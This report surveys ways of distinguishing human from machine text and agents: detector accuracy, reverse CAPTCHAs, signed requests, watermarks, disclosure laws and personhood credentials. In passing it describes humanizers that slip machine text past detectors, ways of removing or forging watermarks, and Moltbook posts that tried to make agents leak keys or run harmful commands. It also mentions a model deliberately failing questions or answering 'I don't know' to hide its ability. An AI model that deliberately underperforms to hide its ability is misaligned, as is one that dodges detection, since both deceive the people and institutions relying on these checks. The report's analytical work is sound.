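A detector that makes no mistakes on *n* independent human texts could still have a false-positive rate as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. This upper limit is 0.03% for Pangram in this test and 0.6% in Epoch AI's smaller one. The sample also has to resemble the texts the tester will meet. Desai and colleagues left all non-English documents out of the false-positive count because they suspected that some had been machine-translated.

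### Texts that are harder to classify

The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake* reports the company's claim that Pangram 4 catches 99.66% of machine text and wrongly flags about one human document in 24,000. *SnapJudge* (2026) tested the same version on mathematical proofs extracted from PDF files, and Pangram caught only 32% of the machine-written ones, a low rate that an average over many genres can hide. Proofs use many set phrases and symbols, which may leave a writer little choice of wording.

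Short texts are also hard to classify, which matters to anyone moderating chats and comments. Jabarian and Imas examined passages under 50 words separately. Pangram's false-positive rate stayed at or near zero for blogs and news but rose to 2.5% for restaurant reviews, while GPTZero's rose to 3.3%. OriginalityAI returned no score for some of the passages. Version 3.1 of Pangram's detector requires at least 75 words (Pangram, 2026), which rules out most chat messages unless the tester joins several together.

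Operators can also use a humanizer, a program that rewrites machine text to get it past detectors. When Jabarian and Imas ran their machine passages through StealthGPT, GPTZero missed about half or more of them in most genres, but Pangram still caught nearly all of the longer ones. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) used another humanizer, Undetectable AI, to rewrite machine-made versions of academic abstracts, and Pangram and GPTZero each missed about 96% or more of them. The abstracts were short and the humanizer was newer, so it is hard to say which difference mattered more. But an operator needs to find only one humanizer that works, and a detector that resists one may fail against the next.

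Karr and colleagues did not check whether the humanized abstracts kept their scientific meaning. Someone who needs a correct abstract may have to fix the humanized version by hand, which makes this way of disguising text less convenient than it appears from the detection figures.

### Expert readers

Some people are also very good at recognising machine text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, showed readers English non-fiction articles, half written by people and half by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or o1-pro. Four readers who seldom used chatbots, or never used them for writing, did little better than chance, as they judged 57% of the machine articles in their batch and about 52% of the human ones to be machine-written. They were nevertheless confident in their answers.

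Five readers who often used chatbots for writing did far better. Their majority vote was wrong on only one of 300 articles, an o1-pro article they judged to be human. The vote stayed reliable even when the researchers had paraphrased the text or instructed the model to avoid typical machine wording. The readers noticed words that models use often, such as "testament" and "crucial", and vaguely optimistic endings. They also knew that people make more grammatical mistakes than models, whereas the inexperienced readers believed the opposite.

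Individual experts were less reliable, wrongly flagging between 1% and 12% of the human articles. One caught only 17% of the unaltered o1-pro articles and none of the disguised ones. The majority vote wrongly flagged none of the 150 human articles, but with a sample that small, the true rate could be as high as 2%. Each reader earned $2 per article, so a panel of five costs $10 per text, while Jabarian and Imas put Pangram's average price at about two cents. A panel is affordable for a disputed prize or a misconduct hearing but too expensive for routine screening.

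Long experience of reading essays does not make up for a lack of experience with chatbots. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) asked five admissions officers to judge 100 application essays and scored them against GPTZero's classifications, which were assumed to be correct. The officers had an AUROC of 0.70, better than guessing but far below commercial detectors.

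### What a 1% false-positive rate means

Suppose a university receives 10,000 essays, of which machines wrote 100. A detector catches 97% of machine essays and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. It will flag 97 machine essays and 99 human ones, so just over half of the flagged students wrote their own work.

The detector's accuracy, the share of its verdicts that are right, is 99%, but a program that called every essay human would also be 99% accurate. As with visitors to a website, how far to trust a flag depends on how common machine-written texts are. The next table shows the probability that a flagged text is machine-written if the detector catches 97% of machine texts.

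| Share of texts that are machine-written | 1% of human texts flagged | 0.1% flagged | 0.01% flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9% | 49% | 91% |
| 1% | 49% | 91% | 99% |
| 10% | 92% | 99% | 99.9% |

Lowering the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.01% can turn a flag that is right only about half the time into strong evidence. The difference matters even more for people whose work is checked repeatedly. If each of a student's 50 honest essays has an independent 1% chance of being falsely flagged, the student has a 39% chance of at least one false flag. At a rate of 0.01%, that chance falls to 0.5%.

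Jabarian and Imas suggest that an institution first decide what false-positive rate it can tolerate, then set each detector's threshold to meet that limit and choose the detector that misses the least machine text. In their sample, Pangram still caught nearly all machine text when the limit was 0.5%.

Machine text can be common. Isley and colleagues ran GPTZero on 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy. In 2025, it flagged 56% of applicants, with high confidence, for submitting at least one essay written mainly by AI, which the programme forbade. At the same setting, it had wrongly flagged 0.8% of applicants before ChatGPT. If that rate still holds, fewer than one in 60 of the applicants flagged in 2025 were flagged wrongly.

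Some detectors display a percentage, such as "98% AI-generated". Schnell points out that this figure may be a score from the model, a share of sentences or a comparison with other texts, so it isn't necessarily the probability that a machine wrote the text.

A detector's error rates are easier to correct for when estimating how much of a collection is machine-written than when judging a single text. If a detector flags 3% of web pages, wrongly flags 1% of human pages and catches 90% of machine ones, the true share of machine pages is (3 − 1) / (90 − 1), or about 2.2%. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) corrects its estimates for both wrongly flagged human pages and missed machine pages.

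### When a person and a model both contribute

The calculations so far treat every text as wholly human or wholly machine-written, but many texts are a mix. For example, a student may ask a model to correct the grammar of a finished essay, or may write every sentence themselves from a model's outline. Schnell argues that people have to decide which of these counts as "AI-written" before they can state a detector's error rate.

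Karr and colleagues tested how detectors handle a common case, text edited by AI, using 642 published abstracts, 306 of them from before ChatGPT. At a threshold of 0.5, Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the 306 older abstracts in their original form. After a model rewrote those abstracts to improve the prose, Pangram flagged 64% and GPTZero 38%. For rewritten abstracts from 2023 to 2025, the figures were 80% and 49%. Karr and colleagues conclude that a student who openly uses AI for editing is more likely to be punished than one who cheats and then uses a humanizer.

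That conclusion needs some qualification, because the model was instructed to make the prose sound more human and to make at least some changes, which goes beyond correcting grammar. The flags were also correct in that a model had produced much of the wording. A university makes a mistake if it treats a flag as proof that the student didn't do the thinking, or that the student broke the rules when the rules allow editing.

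Some detectors now try to identify what a machine contributed to a text. Pangram 3.1 labels passages as human, lightly assisted, moderately assisted or machine-generated. Desai and colleagues asked models to judge the ideas and the prose separately. On their smaller sample, Fable 5.2 correctly identified who supplied the ideas 97% of the time. The hardest texts were stories that people had written in their own words from a machine's ideas. Fable 5.2 identified the ideas as a machine's in 98% of these stories, but Gemini 4 Argon did so in only 30%. Even a reliable test of who supplied the ideas couldn't show whether a student had discussed the essay with a chatbot and rejected most of its suggestions.

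### Non-native writers

The best-known evidence of unfairness is a 2023 study by Weixin Liang and colleagues, which Schnell describes. They ran seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for TOEFL, a test of English. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays, and 89 of the 91 were flagged by at least one detector. This is probably because people writing in a second language often use a smaller vocabulary and more familiar constructions, so their text has lower perplexity, meaning its words are more predictable. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the essays' vocabulary, the average false-positive rate fell to 11.6%, even though a machine had now helped to write them.

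The finding doesn't seem to hold for the leading detectors today. Isley and colleagues found no higher false-positive rate for international applicants or for those who had submitted English test scores. Pangram wrongly labelled only 0.3% of all applicants as "AI" in the years before ChatGPT. Schnell also cites a 2024 study by Yang Jiang and colleagues, who built detectors for essays from an American graduate admissions test and found no disadvantage for non-native writers. However, people applying to a competitive master's programme in English probably write the language better than most learners. Neither result rules out the problem in older or free detectors that a teacher might find online.

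Non-native writers may also face more accusations even if a detector is no more likely to flag their unaided writing. In 2025, GPTZero flagged 69% of international applicants and 39% of domestic ones, and the low false-positive rate suggests that most of this gap reflects real use of AI. Where the rules allow writers to use a model to translate or polish a text, a detector is most likely to flag the people who most need that help.

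### Accusations and anonymity

The admissions officers gave lower marks to essays they thought a machine had written, and the gap remained after Isley and colleagues controlled for the essays' measured quality and GPTZero's result. An honest applicant could lose a place because a reader guessed wrongly, without ever being formally accused or learning why.

In May 2026, critics accused a Commonwealth Short Story Prize entrant of using AI. *Granta*, which had published the story, asked Claude whether a machine had written it, and many people mocked the magazine for doing so. An investigation cleared the author, and the story won the overall prize. Desai and colleagues argue that *Granta* was only a few months early, because the newest models are much better at detecting machine-written text. But a model's verdict is still a judgement about wording. Schnell recommends evidence from outside the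 text, such as drafts, supervised writing or a conversation in which the writer has to defend or extend the argument.

A further risk of using a language model as a detector is that it may identify the human author. Desai and colleagues gave Fable 5.2 about 15,000 anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference, one at a time, without a list of candidates or access to the web. The organisers had never published the reviews or the reviewers' names. The model named the right reviewer for 55% of the reviews. It did best with people whose writing it had probably seen often in training, so anonymous writers who have published a lot under their own names are the most likely to be identified.

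## Proving that the other end is a machine

A machine posing as a person can fail a hard question on purpose, but an AI agent that needs to show that it is a machine gains nothing by failing. Some websites now serve agents and try to keep out people, simple scripts or both. On these sites, a correct answer is again evidence of a machine. A wrong answer suggests that the visitor is not a capable agent, since such an agent would have tried to answer correctly and probably succeeded.

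A reverse CAPTCHA is a challenge meant to admit AI agents and keep people out. In Turing's example, slow arithmetic would expose a man posing as the machine, because he has no computer. Today, anyone who wants to pass as an agent can give the challenge to a language model.

### Moltbook's arithmetic problems

Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum where only AI agents may post, opened in late January 2026. Owners set up their agents, often with the open-source program OpenClaw, and can watch what they write. At first the site barely enforced its AI-only rule. Fortune (2026) reported that the security company Wiz had found no checks to tell real AI from scripts. *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Wiz traced more than 1.6 million registered agents to about 17,000 human owners, and that a Wiz researcher had his own agent register a million accounts.

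Simple scripts took advantage. *When Agents Talk*, by the AI security company 10a Labs (2026), describes 4,999 posts made in a single minute on 31 January, probably by one operator.

Moltbook added a test in early February. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (Wilson, Dang and colleagues, 2026), based on 13 agents the researchers ran on the site, describes it as an arithmetic word problem in scrambled text. An account has five minutes to answer, and Moltbook suspends it after ten failures.

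Five minutes is long enough for a patient person to decipher the text and do the sum, and pasting the problem into a chatbot takes far less time. 10a Labs confirm that people can pass the test by hand or with a model and then post through the same software interface that agents use.

The test can also reject a machine. *Autoreflection* (2026) describes an account called eudaemon_0 that posted 6,224 comments in 11 days. Nearly half of its comments came less than five seconds after the previous one, so software was almost certainly posting them. Moltbook suspended the account for failing the test and later reinstated it.

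It isn't clear why eudaemon_0 failed, but some well-designed agents would also fail. A cautious agent treats anything it reads on a website as untrusted and does not follow instructions there. *Autoreflection* points out that such an agent could not answer a challenge that arrives as part of the site's content. Agents on Moltbook have good reason to be cautious, since 10a Labs classified 3,378 of 228,684 posts as malicious, including attempts to steal login keys and to make agents run harmful commands.

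### Browser Use's sign-up puzzle

Browser Use, whose software lets agents operate web browsers, tried a similar test for agents opening an account. Secilmis explains in *Prove You Are a Robot* that a program picked a type of maths problem, its numbers and a language at random, and spelled out the numbers in that language. It then mixed capital and small letters, inserted random symbols and broke up the spacing.

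One example posed an old puzzle using Toki Pona, an invented language with a very small vocabulary, in which *luka* means five. In the deciphered puzzle, two trains 100 miles apart approach each other at a combined speed of 118 miles per hour, and a bird flies back and forth between them at 116 miles per hour until they meet. The trains meet after 100/118 hours, so the bird flies 116 × 100/118, or about 98.3 miles.

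A person with a Toki Pona dictionary could solve this puzzle, given enough time. It deterred people mainly by annoying them, and Secilmis expected them to give up and use the usual sign-up instead. Because they had that option, the puzzle didn't need to be very reliable.

The company retired the puzzle in August 2026. It now tells most users to create an API key, which is a password for software, and give it to their agent. A key shows whose account the visitor is using, which is probably what a company with paying customers most needs to know, but it doesn't show whether the visitor is a person, a script or an agent.

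### Challenges that a short script can pass

Independent developers have built reverse CAPTCHAs too. Xu and colleagues reviewed five of them in March 2026 and found that none of them requires a language model. The tasks include decoding a string of characters, listing prime numbers, and calculating a hash (a fixed-length code derived from data). People can't do these quickly, but a script of about ten lines can, so passing shows only that the visitor is using a computer program.

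One of the five, Agent Captcha, describes its calculation in ordinary English, so the visitor has to understand the instructions. Xu and colleagues think a script with a simple language parser could still pass. Browser Use's puzzle had a similar weakness, because a programmer who collected enough examples could write a script to strip out the symbols, recognise the type of problem and look up the number words.

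Operators who only want to keep people off a site may not mind letting scripts in, but scripts produced the flood of spam on Moltbook.

### How aCAPTCHA separates people, scripts and agents

Xu and colleagues designed aCAPTCHA to keep out both people and scripts. It tests whether a visitor can act (on the web, by sending requests to the right addresses), reason about text it hasn't seen before, and remember earlier parts of the exchange. The visitor must do each of these within a time limit.

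| Visitor | Acts in time | Reasons in time | Remembers in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | No | No | No |
| Script with fixed rules | Yes | No | Yes |
| Script that only passes text to a model | No | Yes | Sometimes |
| Agent | Yes | Yes | Yes |

People have all three capabilities, but they are too slow to meet the definition. The definition also ignores how a program is built, so a script becomes an agent if a programmer gives it the missing capabilities, for example by connecting it to a language model and letting it send web requests.

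The challenge has three rounds:

1. The server sends a dense technical report of several hundred words with a question about it. The visitor has 15 seconds to work out the answer and submit it.
2. The server sends a second report that refers back to the first without repeating the answer, using phrases such as "the enzyme previously identified as anomalous". It may also overturn the earlier conclusion.
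3. The server sends a third report, and the question depends on the findings of both earlier rounds.

A wrong or late answer ends the session. To defeat keyword searches, the reports describe every candidate answer favourably, scatter the relevant facts across several paragraphs, and include a plausible but wrong conclusion early on.

The time limit has to fall between machine speed and human speed. Xu and colleagues calculate the minimum time a person needs from published measurements of reading and typing. For a report of *L* tokens (a token is about three-quarters of a word) and an answer of *A* tokens, the minimum in seconds is

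*L*/5 + 0.35 + *A*/0.9.

The three terms are, in order, the times needed to read the report, choose a response and type it. An average report has 682 tokens, and an answer has at most 10. The total is therefore 136.4 + 0.35 + 11.1, or about 148 seconds, nearly ten times the limit.

The formula assumes that a person reads every word, but someone in a hurry would read the question first and skim. Even so, a person who types a two-token answer has about 12 seconds left to read, enough for about 60 of the 682 tokens. An unaided person seems unlikely to pass three such rounds often.

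### Trials with one agent and no people

Xu and colleagues tried the challenge on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running the model Claude Opus 4.6. They gave it a description of the task and a web address but no special software. It took a median of 7.1 seconds per round.

In the reported results, 18 of 20 sessions (90%) stayed within the time limit, but that figure doesn't measure whether the answers were right. Some sessions ended early on wrong answers, so the agent played only 47 of a possible 60 rounds. Twenty of those were first rounds, which leaves 27 for the second and third. Every session that reached round three also played round two, so at most 13 sessions reached the last round, and the agent passed the whole test at most 65% of the time. A site using this version would have turned away at least a third of the visits from a leading agent of early 2026, though newer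 models may do better.

The researchers simulated 500 human attempts at the challenge instead of testing it with real people. They drew reading speeds and thinking times at random from ranges based on earlier research. The median simulated attempt took about 250 seconds and the fastest about 80. A simulation like this can't reveal shortcuts its designers didn't think of, and looking for those would be the main reason to run a trial with people. The researchers acknowledge that such a trial is still needed. They also didn't test any scripts, arguing that the design excludes them.

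### Asking only whether a model took part

Xu and Li's *Proof-of-Agentness* (October 2026) proposes the more modest goal of obtaining evidence that a language model took part in an interaction. Their rationale is that a script can submit junk almost for free, whereas every use of a model costs its operator something, much as solving a CAPTCHA takes a person time and attention.

This time, eight language models, mostly small and cheap, and two scripts answered the same 100 questions. Each question was about a report of 591 to 1,090 words. The models scored from 85% to 100%, and 96.5% overall. A script that picked out text close to the question's keywords scored 21%, and one that looked for simple factual statements scored 4%.

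A 21% success rate is too high if a site allows unlimited attempts. If each attempt is independent, ten tries would get the better script through about 91% of the time and take about 0.03 seconds of computing. Requiring three correct answers in a row would cut its chance to 0.9%, while an average model would pass 90% of the time. As with CAPTCHAs, repetition helps only while there is a gap between the success rates. A programmer who had studied many of the questions might write a much better script than these two, so Xu and Li recommend keeping the question templates secret and replacing them regularly.

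An operator can also use a model to pass the test and then switch to a script. The models used an average of 1,647 tokens per challenge. If one pass allows 1,000 posts, that is fewer than two tokens per post, which would hardly discourage a spammer. Testing more often would require more tokens from spammers and honest agents alike.

Xu and Li also tried to recognise agents from their behaviour on a shopping site, without setting them a challenge. Four classifiers averaged 95.8% accuracy and never labelled a person as a machine, but the test data contained only 24 human visits, from four people. Telling scripts from agents was harder, and two of the classifiers labelled about 13% of the script visits as agents.

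### A person with a model

None of these tests can exclude a person who passes the questions on to a model, though Xu and colleagues argued that any human step would push the response past the time limit. They added that if the model does everything itself, it is an agent by their definition.

But 15 seconds is long enough for a person to get the answer from a model. In the tests by Xu and Li, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite took a median of 1.6 seconds to answer questions about even longer reports, and it was right 95% of the time. A person would have about 13 seconds left to copy the report, paste it into a chat window and send back the answer, and a small program could do the copying for them. After passing the test, the person could write every post by hand.

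A correct answer shows only that the visitor had access to a model at that moment, so a pass can lose its value as evidence when people use models too. Suppose half of the visitors are agents and half are people, and that a person without help never passes. If half of the people use a model, and those people pass as often as agents do, the likelihood ratio for a pass is only 2. A pass then raises the chance that the visitor is an agent from 50% to 67%. If all of the people use a model, the ratio is 1 and the chance stays at 50%.

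A shorter limit would stop people who copy by hand, but not people who use a program to do it. It would also exclude agents that run on slower models or have a poor connection.

### Who decides what a Moltbook agent posts

Even when a model writes every word, a person may have told it what to write. *On Moltbook* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an *MIT Technology Review* article that describes the bots' posts on Moltbook as closer to puppetry than autonomy. People create and verify the accounts and write the prompts, and some of the most widely shared comments came from people posing as bots.

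The timing of an agent's posts may help show how much a person directs it, which a reverse CAPTCHA can't measure. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) used the schedule on which OpenClaw agents wake up, typically every four hours or more, and decide whether to post. When an owner tells an agent to post immediately, its posts become less evenly spaced. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by their average. Gaps of 3.8, 4.0 and 4.2 hours give 0.05, while gaps of 0.2, 1.0 and 10.8 hours, which have the same average, give about 1.5.

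Li took a score below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and a score above 1 as a sign of human prompting. Of 7,807 accounts with at least three posts, 26.5% fell in the first group, 36.8% in the second and 36.7% in between. Li also traced six stories that attracted wide attention, such as the agents' invention of a religion, to the accounts that started them. None was clearly autonomous. Three had irregular timing, one was mixed, and two had posted too little to classify.

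When Moltbook reopened after a shutdown of about 44 hours, owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Irregular accounts made up 87.7% of those that posted in the first six hours, compared with 36.9% overall. This supports Li's interpretation, because attentive owners would be the first to reconnect their agents and the most likely to tell them what to post.

The timing of posts doesn't show who wrote any particular one, however. An agent may post irregularly because its server fails or because it finds little to respond to, and an account with three posts gives only two gaps to measure. A person can schedule their own writing to appear every four hours. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026), which analysed Moltbook data up to the end of March, concluded that outsiders could not tell whether a given account was autonomous, directed by a person or operated by one.

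### Signed requests

A machine can also identify itself without taking a test. Web Bot Auth, a draft internet standard, lets an agent sign its requests to a website. The agent's operator creates two linked numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it registers. The agent's software uses the private key to calculate a signature for each request, and the website checks that signature against the public key. Without the private key, nobody can produce a signature that passes. The signature can also cover the site's address and an expiry time, so that a copied signature won't work on another site or after it expires.

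The web-security company Cloudflare already recognises agents that sign their requests. Xu and colleagues describe a Visa system, built on the same standard, that lets shops identify a registered agent, link it to a customer and control its payments. Google's reCAPTCHA also uses these signatures to help identify traffic from agents, and then estimates what the agent intends to do.

Unlike reverse CAPTCHAs, signatures let a site tell one company's agents from another's, and they don't require anyone to solve a puzzle. The site can then set different rules for each company's agents and complain to a known operator if something goes wrong.

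But a signature shows only that the sender had the key. Xu and Li point out that an operator can use the key to sign requests from an ordinary script, just as a program can log in to a person's account with the right password. The signature also doesn't show how closely a person is directing the agent.

### How a watermark gets into a text

Signatures help with visits to a website, but they are lost when someone copies text out of a chatbot. A statistical watermark stays in the copied text because it is a pattern in the choice of words. In a design that researchers at the University of Maryland published in 2023, the software that runs the model uses a secret key and the previous word to divide the vocabulary at random into "green" and "red" words, then raises the probability of the green words before the model chooses the next one. The division changes with the previous word, so a reader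 sees no fixed list of favoured words.

Suppose a model is finishing the sentence "The weather was" and has four possible next words. Half of the vocabulary is green. The software triples the weight of every green word, then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1.

| Next word | Colour | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| cold | Red | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| mild | Green | 0.30 | 0.45 |
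| awful | Green | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| lovely | Red | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The chance of a green word has risen from 50% to 75%, and any of the four words still makes a sensible sentence.

To check a text, a tester who has the key works out which words were green at each point and counts them. A person who knows nothing about the key will use green words about half the time. If *G* of the *n* words are green, the test calculates

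*z* = (*G* − *n*/2) / √(*n*/4),

which has the same form as the count of engine moves in chess. In 200 words, a person would use about 100 green words. A model that had choices like the one above at every word would use about 150, which gives a *z* of 7.1. Chance alone would practically never produce that, so a watermark can provide much stronger evidence than a detector that has to guess from style. With the same model, *z* reaches 4 after about 64 words on average.

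### Where watermarks work and where they fail

A watermark depends on the model having a real choice of words. If the next word is 99% certain and is red, tripling the weight of the green words lowers its probability only to about 97%. Names, dates, sums and computer code therefore carry little of the pattern. Short replies also carry little of it, so a model that hides its ability by answering "I don't know" leaves the tester almost nothing to count.

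Editing weakens the pattern quickly, because each word's colour depends on the word before it. If someone replaces a third of the words at random, only 4/9 of the neighbouring pairs stay intact. The share of green words falls from 75% to about 61%, and *z* for a 200-word text drops from 7.1 to 3.1. The tester would then need about 324 words to reach a *z* of 4. Paraphrasing the whole text with another model, or translating it, can remove the watermark.

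If only the company has the secret key, everyone else must rely on the company to check texts. If the company publishes the key, anyone can use it to remove the watermark, or to make a person's work look like a machine's by writing it with mostly green words. People have sometimes worked out enough of the pattern to do this without the key.

Google uses a watermark called SynthID in text from its Gemini app and has released the method for other developers. OpenAI said in 2024 that it had developed a text watermark but was still weighing the risks, including that it might stigmatize people who use AI to help them write in a second language. Anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can leave the watermark out, so its absence doesn't show that a person wrote the text. A watermark can show that a particular company's model produced a piece of text, but a person may have pasted that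 text into their own account.

### What the law requires

Some laws now require companies to identify their machines as machines. In the European Union, the main rules are in Article 50 of the AI Act, which began to apply on 2 August 2026. Companies that supply AI systems meant to interact directly with people must make sure those people learn they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious from the context. Systems that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crime are exempt.

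Article 50 also requires suppliers to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect, as far as technically feasible. The duty does not cover tools that only help with standard editing or that leave the user's material substantially unchanged. The European Commission proposed giving systems already on the market until February 2027 to comply. In May 2026, negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed on a shorter extension, to 2 December 2026.

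Organisations that use AI must disclose deepfakes, which are realistic but false images, recordings or videos. They must also label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Breaking these rules can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

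California has several narrower laws:

- A law in force since July 2019 forbids the use of a bot to mislead people in California about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a purchase or influence their vote. A clear disclosure that the account is a bot is enough to comply.
- A law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires a clear notice if a reasonable person might think they were talking to a human. Operators must also remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, that the chatbot is not human.
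- The AI Transparency Act, which the state postponed from January to August 2026, requires large providers to put hidden marks in AI-generated images, video and audio and to offer a free tool for detecting them. It doesn't cover text.

These laws leave out much of what earlier sections describe. The 2019 law doesn't prohibit a bot from posing as a person to earn money from surveys or to make friends. Under Article 50, an agent that fills in a questionnaire may not count as interacting directly with a person. None of these laws helps a moderator find an operator who has decided to break them.

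### The machines that do not identify themselves

Reverse CAPTCHAs, signatures, watermarks and disclosure rules all depend on cooperation from either the machine's operator or the company that supplies the model. They can still make a site's work easier. Suppose a site has 1,000 visitors, 500 of them machines, and 400 of the machines sign their requests. Of the 600 visitors without a signature, 100 are machines, so the chance that an unsigned visitor is a machine is 17%, down from 50% when no machines sign.

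That chance depends on how sites treat machines that sign. If signing lets an agent skip the puzzle, more operators will do it. If sites use the signature to block agents or charge them more, some operators will stop signing and try to pass their agents off as people. Signed traffic will then look small and well behaved, and unsigned traffic will be harder to judge.

A missing signature is useful evidence only about machines that would normally have signed. An operator who wants an account to pass for a person won't sign its requests, will choose a model without a watermark or paraphrase its output, and will ignore the duty to disclose. These accounts are as likely as people to lack a mark, so a missing mark doesn't help a moderator tell them apart (the likelihood ratio is 1). The remaining option is to ask people to prove they are human with credentials that a machine can't obtain for itself.

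## Proving that a person stands behind an account

If a website can't tell from an account's behaviour whether a person runs it, the site can instead check whether anyone verified that a real person opened the account. An AI agent may write, click and pause as people do, but it can't go to an office in person and has no passport.

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) turned this idea into a general proposal. A personhood credential is a digital token showing that its holder enrolled as a real person, without showing which person. The proposal relies on AI systems being unable to pass for a person offline and, in the researchers' view, unable to break the best cryptography. That view holds only for particular cryptographic schemes, so an issuer has to be able to replace a scheme if somebody finds a weakness in it. An AI system's operator can also pay a person to turn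 up in its place.

### One credential per person from each issuer

An issuer enrols people and gives them credentials, a holder is a person who has one, and a verifier is a website that checks it. The issuer could be a government, a company or a charity. Adler and colleagues set two requirements:

- An issuer gives each person at most one credential, and uses expiry dates or repeated checks to limit its use by anyone else.
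- A holder has a separate pseudonym on every site, and nobody can link these pseudonyms, even if the issuer and the sites pool their records.

If each person can hold only one credential, a site can limit how many messages it counts from each person without judging any message. In 2017, bots sent nearly 18 million comments to a US agency's consultation on internet regulation. If the agency had required a credential with each comment, it could have counted one comment per person without working out which ones a machine had written.

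To enforce the limit, an issuer has to recognise people who have already enrolled. It can rely on documents that are hard to get twice, such as passports, or on biometrics, which are measurements of the body. It can also ask existing members to vouch for new ones, though someone with several circles of friends might enrol several times. Another method is the "pseudonym party", where everyone collects a token at the same moment, so nobody can collect tokens in two places.

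Adler and colleagues want several issuers, so that no single one controls who can take part. But a person can then get a credential from each issuer. A site that accepts three issuers may end up with three accounts per person, which is a much smaller problem than a hundred accounts per person.

### From enrolment to login

Suppose a government agency issues credentials to passport holders, and a woman uses hers to join an anonymous forum.

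1. Her phone generates a private key and a matching public key.
2. The agency reads the signed data on her passport's chip and checks that nobody has enrolled with that passport before.
3. The agency adds her public key to its list of valid keys and marks the passport as used. It doesn't have to record which key belongs to which passport.
4. When she joins the forum, her phone proves that it holds the private key for one of the keys on the list, without showing which one.
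5. The phone also combines her private key with the forum's name to calculate a number called a nullifier, which the forum stores.

If she tries to open a second account, her phone produces the same nullifier, so the forum refuses. If the forum bans her, it can recognise her when she comes back. At an online shop, her phone produces a different nullifier, so the shop and the forum can't match the two. The method resembles one that cryptographers designed for electronic cash to detect when someone spends the same coin twice.

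Losing the phone is harder to deal with. If the agency doesn't know which key is hers, it can't cancel that key and issue another. It could give her backup codes, or make all credentials expire after a short time so that she only has to wait. Keeping a record of her key would make recovery easier but give the agency more information about her.

### What a zero-knowledge proof reveals

Step 4 uses a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the forum check that a statement is true without learning anything else. The phone proves that it holds the private key for one of the public keys on the list, and that the nullifier comes from that private key.

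A toy example shows how this is possible. The private key is 7, and the public key is 13, the remainder when 2⁷ = 128 is divided by 23. Getting from 13 back to 7 is easy with numbers this small, but nobody knows a practical way to do it on an ordinary computer with the enormous numbers in real systems.

1. The phone picks a random number, say 4, and sends 2⁴ = 16.
2. The site replies with a random challenge, say 3.
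3. The phone calculates 4 + 3 × 7 = 25 and sends 3, because the remainders of powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps.
4. The site checks that 2³ matches 16 × 13³. Both leave a remainder of 8.

Someone without the key can prepare an answer to one challenge but not to the others, so they succeed one time in 11 here and almost never with the much larger numbers used in practice. The site also learns nothing about the 7, because anyone who knew the challenge beforehand could fake a record that looks just like a genuine one by choosing the final answer first and working out an opening number to fit it.

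The phone can also use faked exchanges to hide which key it holds. It fakes an exchange for every other key on the list and carries out a genuine one for its own. The site requires all the challenges to add up to a number it picks, so the phone can choose every challenge in advance except one. The site can therefore verify that at least one exchange is genuine but can't tell which. Real systems use more compact proofs because a list may contain millions of keys.

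The proof doesn't reveal who holds the credential, but the site's operator can still see the holder's browser, her internet address and everything she writes. Adler and colleagues warn that credentials don't stop ordinary tracking. A language model may also identify her from her prose, as one identified many anonymous conference reviewers.

### World ID

The largest system of this kind is World ID, from Tools for Humanity. A sphere called the Orb photographs a person's face and irises, and the system checks that the person hasn't enrolled before. Sam Altman co-founded the company and runs OpenAI, where two of the lead researchers on the *Personhood credentials* paper worked. The paper states that it doesn't endorse World ID.

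World needs iris scans because checking that someone is new is much harder than checking that someone is human, and irises differ from person to person more reliably than faces do. An employee can see that a visitor is a person, but to check that the visitor is new, the system has to compare them with everyone already enrolled. World has 17.9 million members, so a face matcher that confused one pair of people in a million would find about 18 false matches for every newcomer. If it confused one pair in a billion, it would wrongly turn away 1.8% of newcomers, and if it confused one in a trillion, it would turn away almost none.

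World reported 17.9 million sign-ups in April 2026, about 1.1 million of them in North America, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026). In April 2025 it had announced 26.1 million World IDs, but only 12.35 million of the holders had verified themselves, according to Protos' *Over half of World ID holders haven’t scanned their eyeballs*. The company had once aimed for a billion people by 2023.

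A site also has to know which level of World ID it is accepting. Biometric Update's *World targets central IDV AI agent management role with selfie biometrics* lists three levels, from a selfie (the weakest) to an official identity document to an Orb scan (the strongest). World released its app in more than 150 countries in October 2026, but EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026) notes that the strongest level still requires a visit to an Orb.

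Earlier versions of World ID tied the credential to the device a person enrolled with. Mobile ID World's *World Ships World ID 4.0 App With Zoom, DocuSign Integrations* describes a redesign that lets people recover a lost account and replace their keys. Each check produces a one-time token for a single service, so services can't track a person by comparing tokens.

### What regulators decided

Privacy authorities have objected to how World collected and stored its data. Bavaria's data protection authority, BayLDA (2024), began investigating in spring 2023 because it saw fundamental risks in the use of iris data. BayLDA (2025) later reprimanded the Worldcoin Foundation for storing iris codes, the numbers that represent each iris, as plain text in a database from July 2023 to May 2024. It also ordered the foundation to erase codes from before mid-December 2024 that the foundation still used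 for certain purposes.

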